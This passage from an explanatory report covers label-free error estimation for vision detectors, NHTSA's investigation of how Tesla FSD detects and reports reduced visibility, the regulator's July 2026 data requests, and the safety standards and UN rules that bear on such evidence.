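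Despite the theorem, detectors built without labels do well when unfamiliar images differ from the training data in overall appearance, as they do in most benchmarks, or when the surrogate task happens to require the same features as the classes. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few labels might be enough to avoid complete blindness.

They also prove that the chance of meeting a class absent from training is never zero, though it can be negligible. With two equally common classes and 100 random training images, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰. They argue, more practically, that developers cannot sample data from the future.

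Label blindness does not apply to average confidence or ATC, because both start from a classifier trained on labels. It applies to fog only by analogy. A network that learned from unlabelled video how hazy a street looks may have discarded the details that determine whether the detector can still find a pedestrian.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

A US investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver assistance system in production cars that has to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time. The driver must pay attention and intervene if needed. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough. The public record does not show how that system works, so the case does not test any published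 estimator.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports. It wanted to assess how well Tesla's FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility, and whether similar crashes had occurred. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA has raised concerns but has not found a defect.

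NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Confidence scores for the objects FSD did detect would not reveal such a miss.

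The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which is weaker than claiming it would have prevented them. In the summary that opened the second stage, NHTSA expressed concern about the system both as originally deployed and as later updated. At that time, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

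Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A shortage of labels can therefore leave crash records incomplete, as well as make a detector's errors harder to measure.

Nine crashes alone do not give an error rate. To calculate a crash rate for glare, fog and dust, investigators would need to know how far cars drove with FSD in those conditions. To calculate how often the warnings worked, they would also need to know how many timely warnings were not followed by a crash.

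### What the regulator asked in July 2026

The agency sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), reduced visibility means conditions that the car cannot clear for itself, as it can clear rain with its wipers. For each condition in which FSD recognises the problem and hands over control, the agency wants to know how long it takes:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it;
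- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during each second of this sequence. Tesla also has to explain how the system identifies an obstruction and state the confidence threshold that triggers each alert. The letter gives confidence scores and sensor status monitoring as examples of how the system might identify one.

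Another request concerns conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla can list only those that its engineers have discovered through sources such as crash reports, driver complaints or labelled test drives, because the system's own record of alerts doesn't include degradation that the system failed to notice.

NHTSA requests the number of true and false positives and true and false negatives for two versions of the detection software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also requests the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten random examples of every condition that triggers the failsafe. The true and false counts require labels, because a false negative can be counted only if someone has established that visibility was degraded when the system raised no alarm.

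Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between false alarms and missed degradation. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks which metrics and tests led to this decision. It also asks about every update Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether these updates affected missed detections.

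The agency comes closest to requesting an estimate without labels when it asks for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has neither these figures nor comparable test data, it must describe how it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions, and why. An estimate made without labels could form part of that answer if Tesla explained the assumption behind it. However, the agency is requesting information, which does not imply that it would accept the estimate as proof that the system is safe.

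The letter also quotes 15 public statements about FSD, and the agency asks whether each one matches what the system can do. One is Tesla's statement that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this may react more slowly to a yellow alert without a chime.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. No reply, recall or closure of the case appears to have become public by early December. Nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In a separate matter, Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted why two of its cars had been stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged.

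Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November for a newer version of the software, in which Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather. This version also has an upgraded vision encoder, the part of the network that turns images into internal features. Tesla would have to check any confidence threshold it had chosen for the old encoder, because the same fog could produce different confidences with the new one.

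Tesla is expanding to new regions while the investigation continues. Twelve European countries had approved the system by early December, and an EU-wide vote was due on 15 December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026).

### Standards and the UN rules

Voluntary industry standards address conditions that developers did not foresee. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part has failed, such as low sun blinding a working camera. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level and keep watching for such scenarios after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends road vehicle safety work to AI components and the data used to develop them.

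UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and indicators that show during use whether that argument still holds. The standard largely leaves developers to choose and justify their evidence, so an error estimate made without labelled data would be only as persuasive as the argument for its assumption about how the data has shifted.

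The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first binding global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, demonstrate that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and continuously monitor and report performance after deployment. Their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

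The rules do not cover assisted systems such as FSD (Supervised). The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Countries that apply the rules under the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027.

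Published summaries of the UN rules do not mention error estimates made without labels, as either allowed or excluded. The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. That leaves room for different kinds of evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring validation to combine simulation, track tests and real-world driving. An estimate made without labels could help a company decide which foggy streets to test first, but it would not replace any of the three.

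Manufacturers have to connect claims, arguments and evidence in the safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Suppose a company claims that its detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians in fog, and its evidence is an estimate from DoC. The argument would have to include DoC's assumption that overconfidence is the same in fog as in clear air, and an assessor would probably want labelled foggy images to support that assumption.

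After deployment, the draft rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences. A crash clearly counts, but if the detector misses a pedestrian and the car happens not to hit them, there may be no occurrence to report. An estimator that needs no labels could pick out batches of recorded footage in which such misses are likely, so that people can label them. Working documents from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), still include how to implement in-service monitoring in practice as a topic for discussion.
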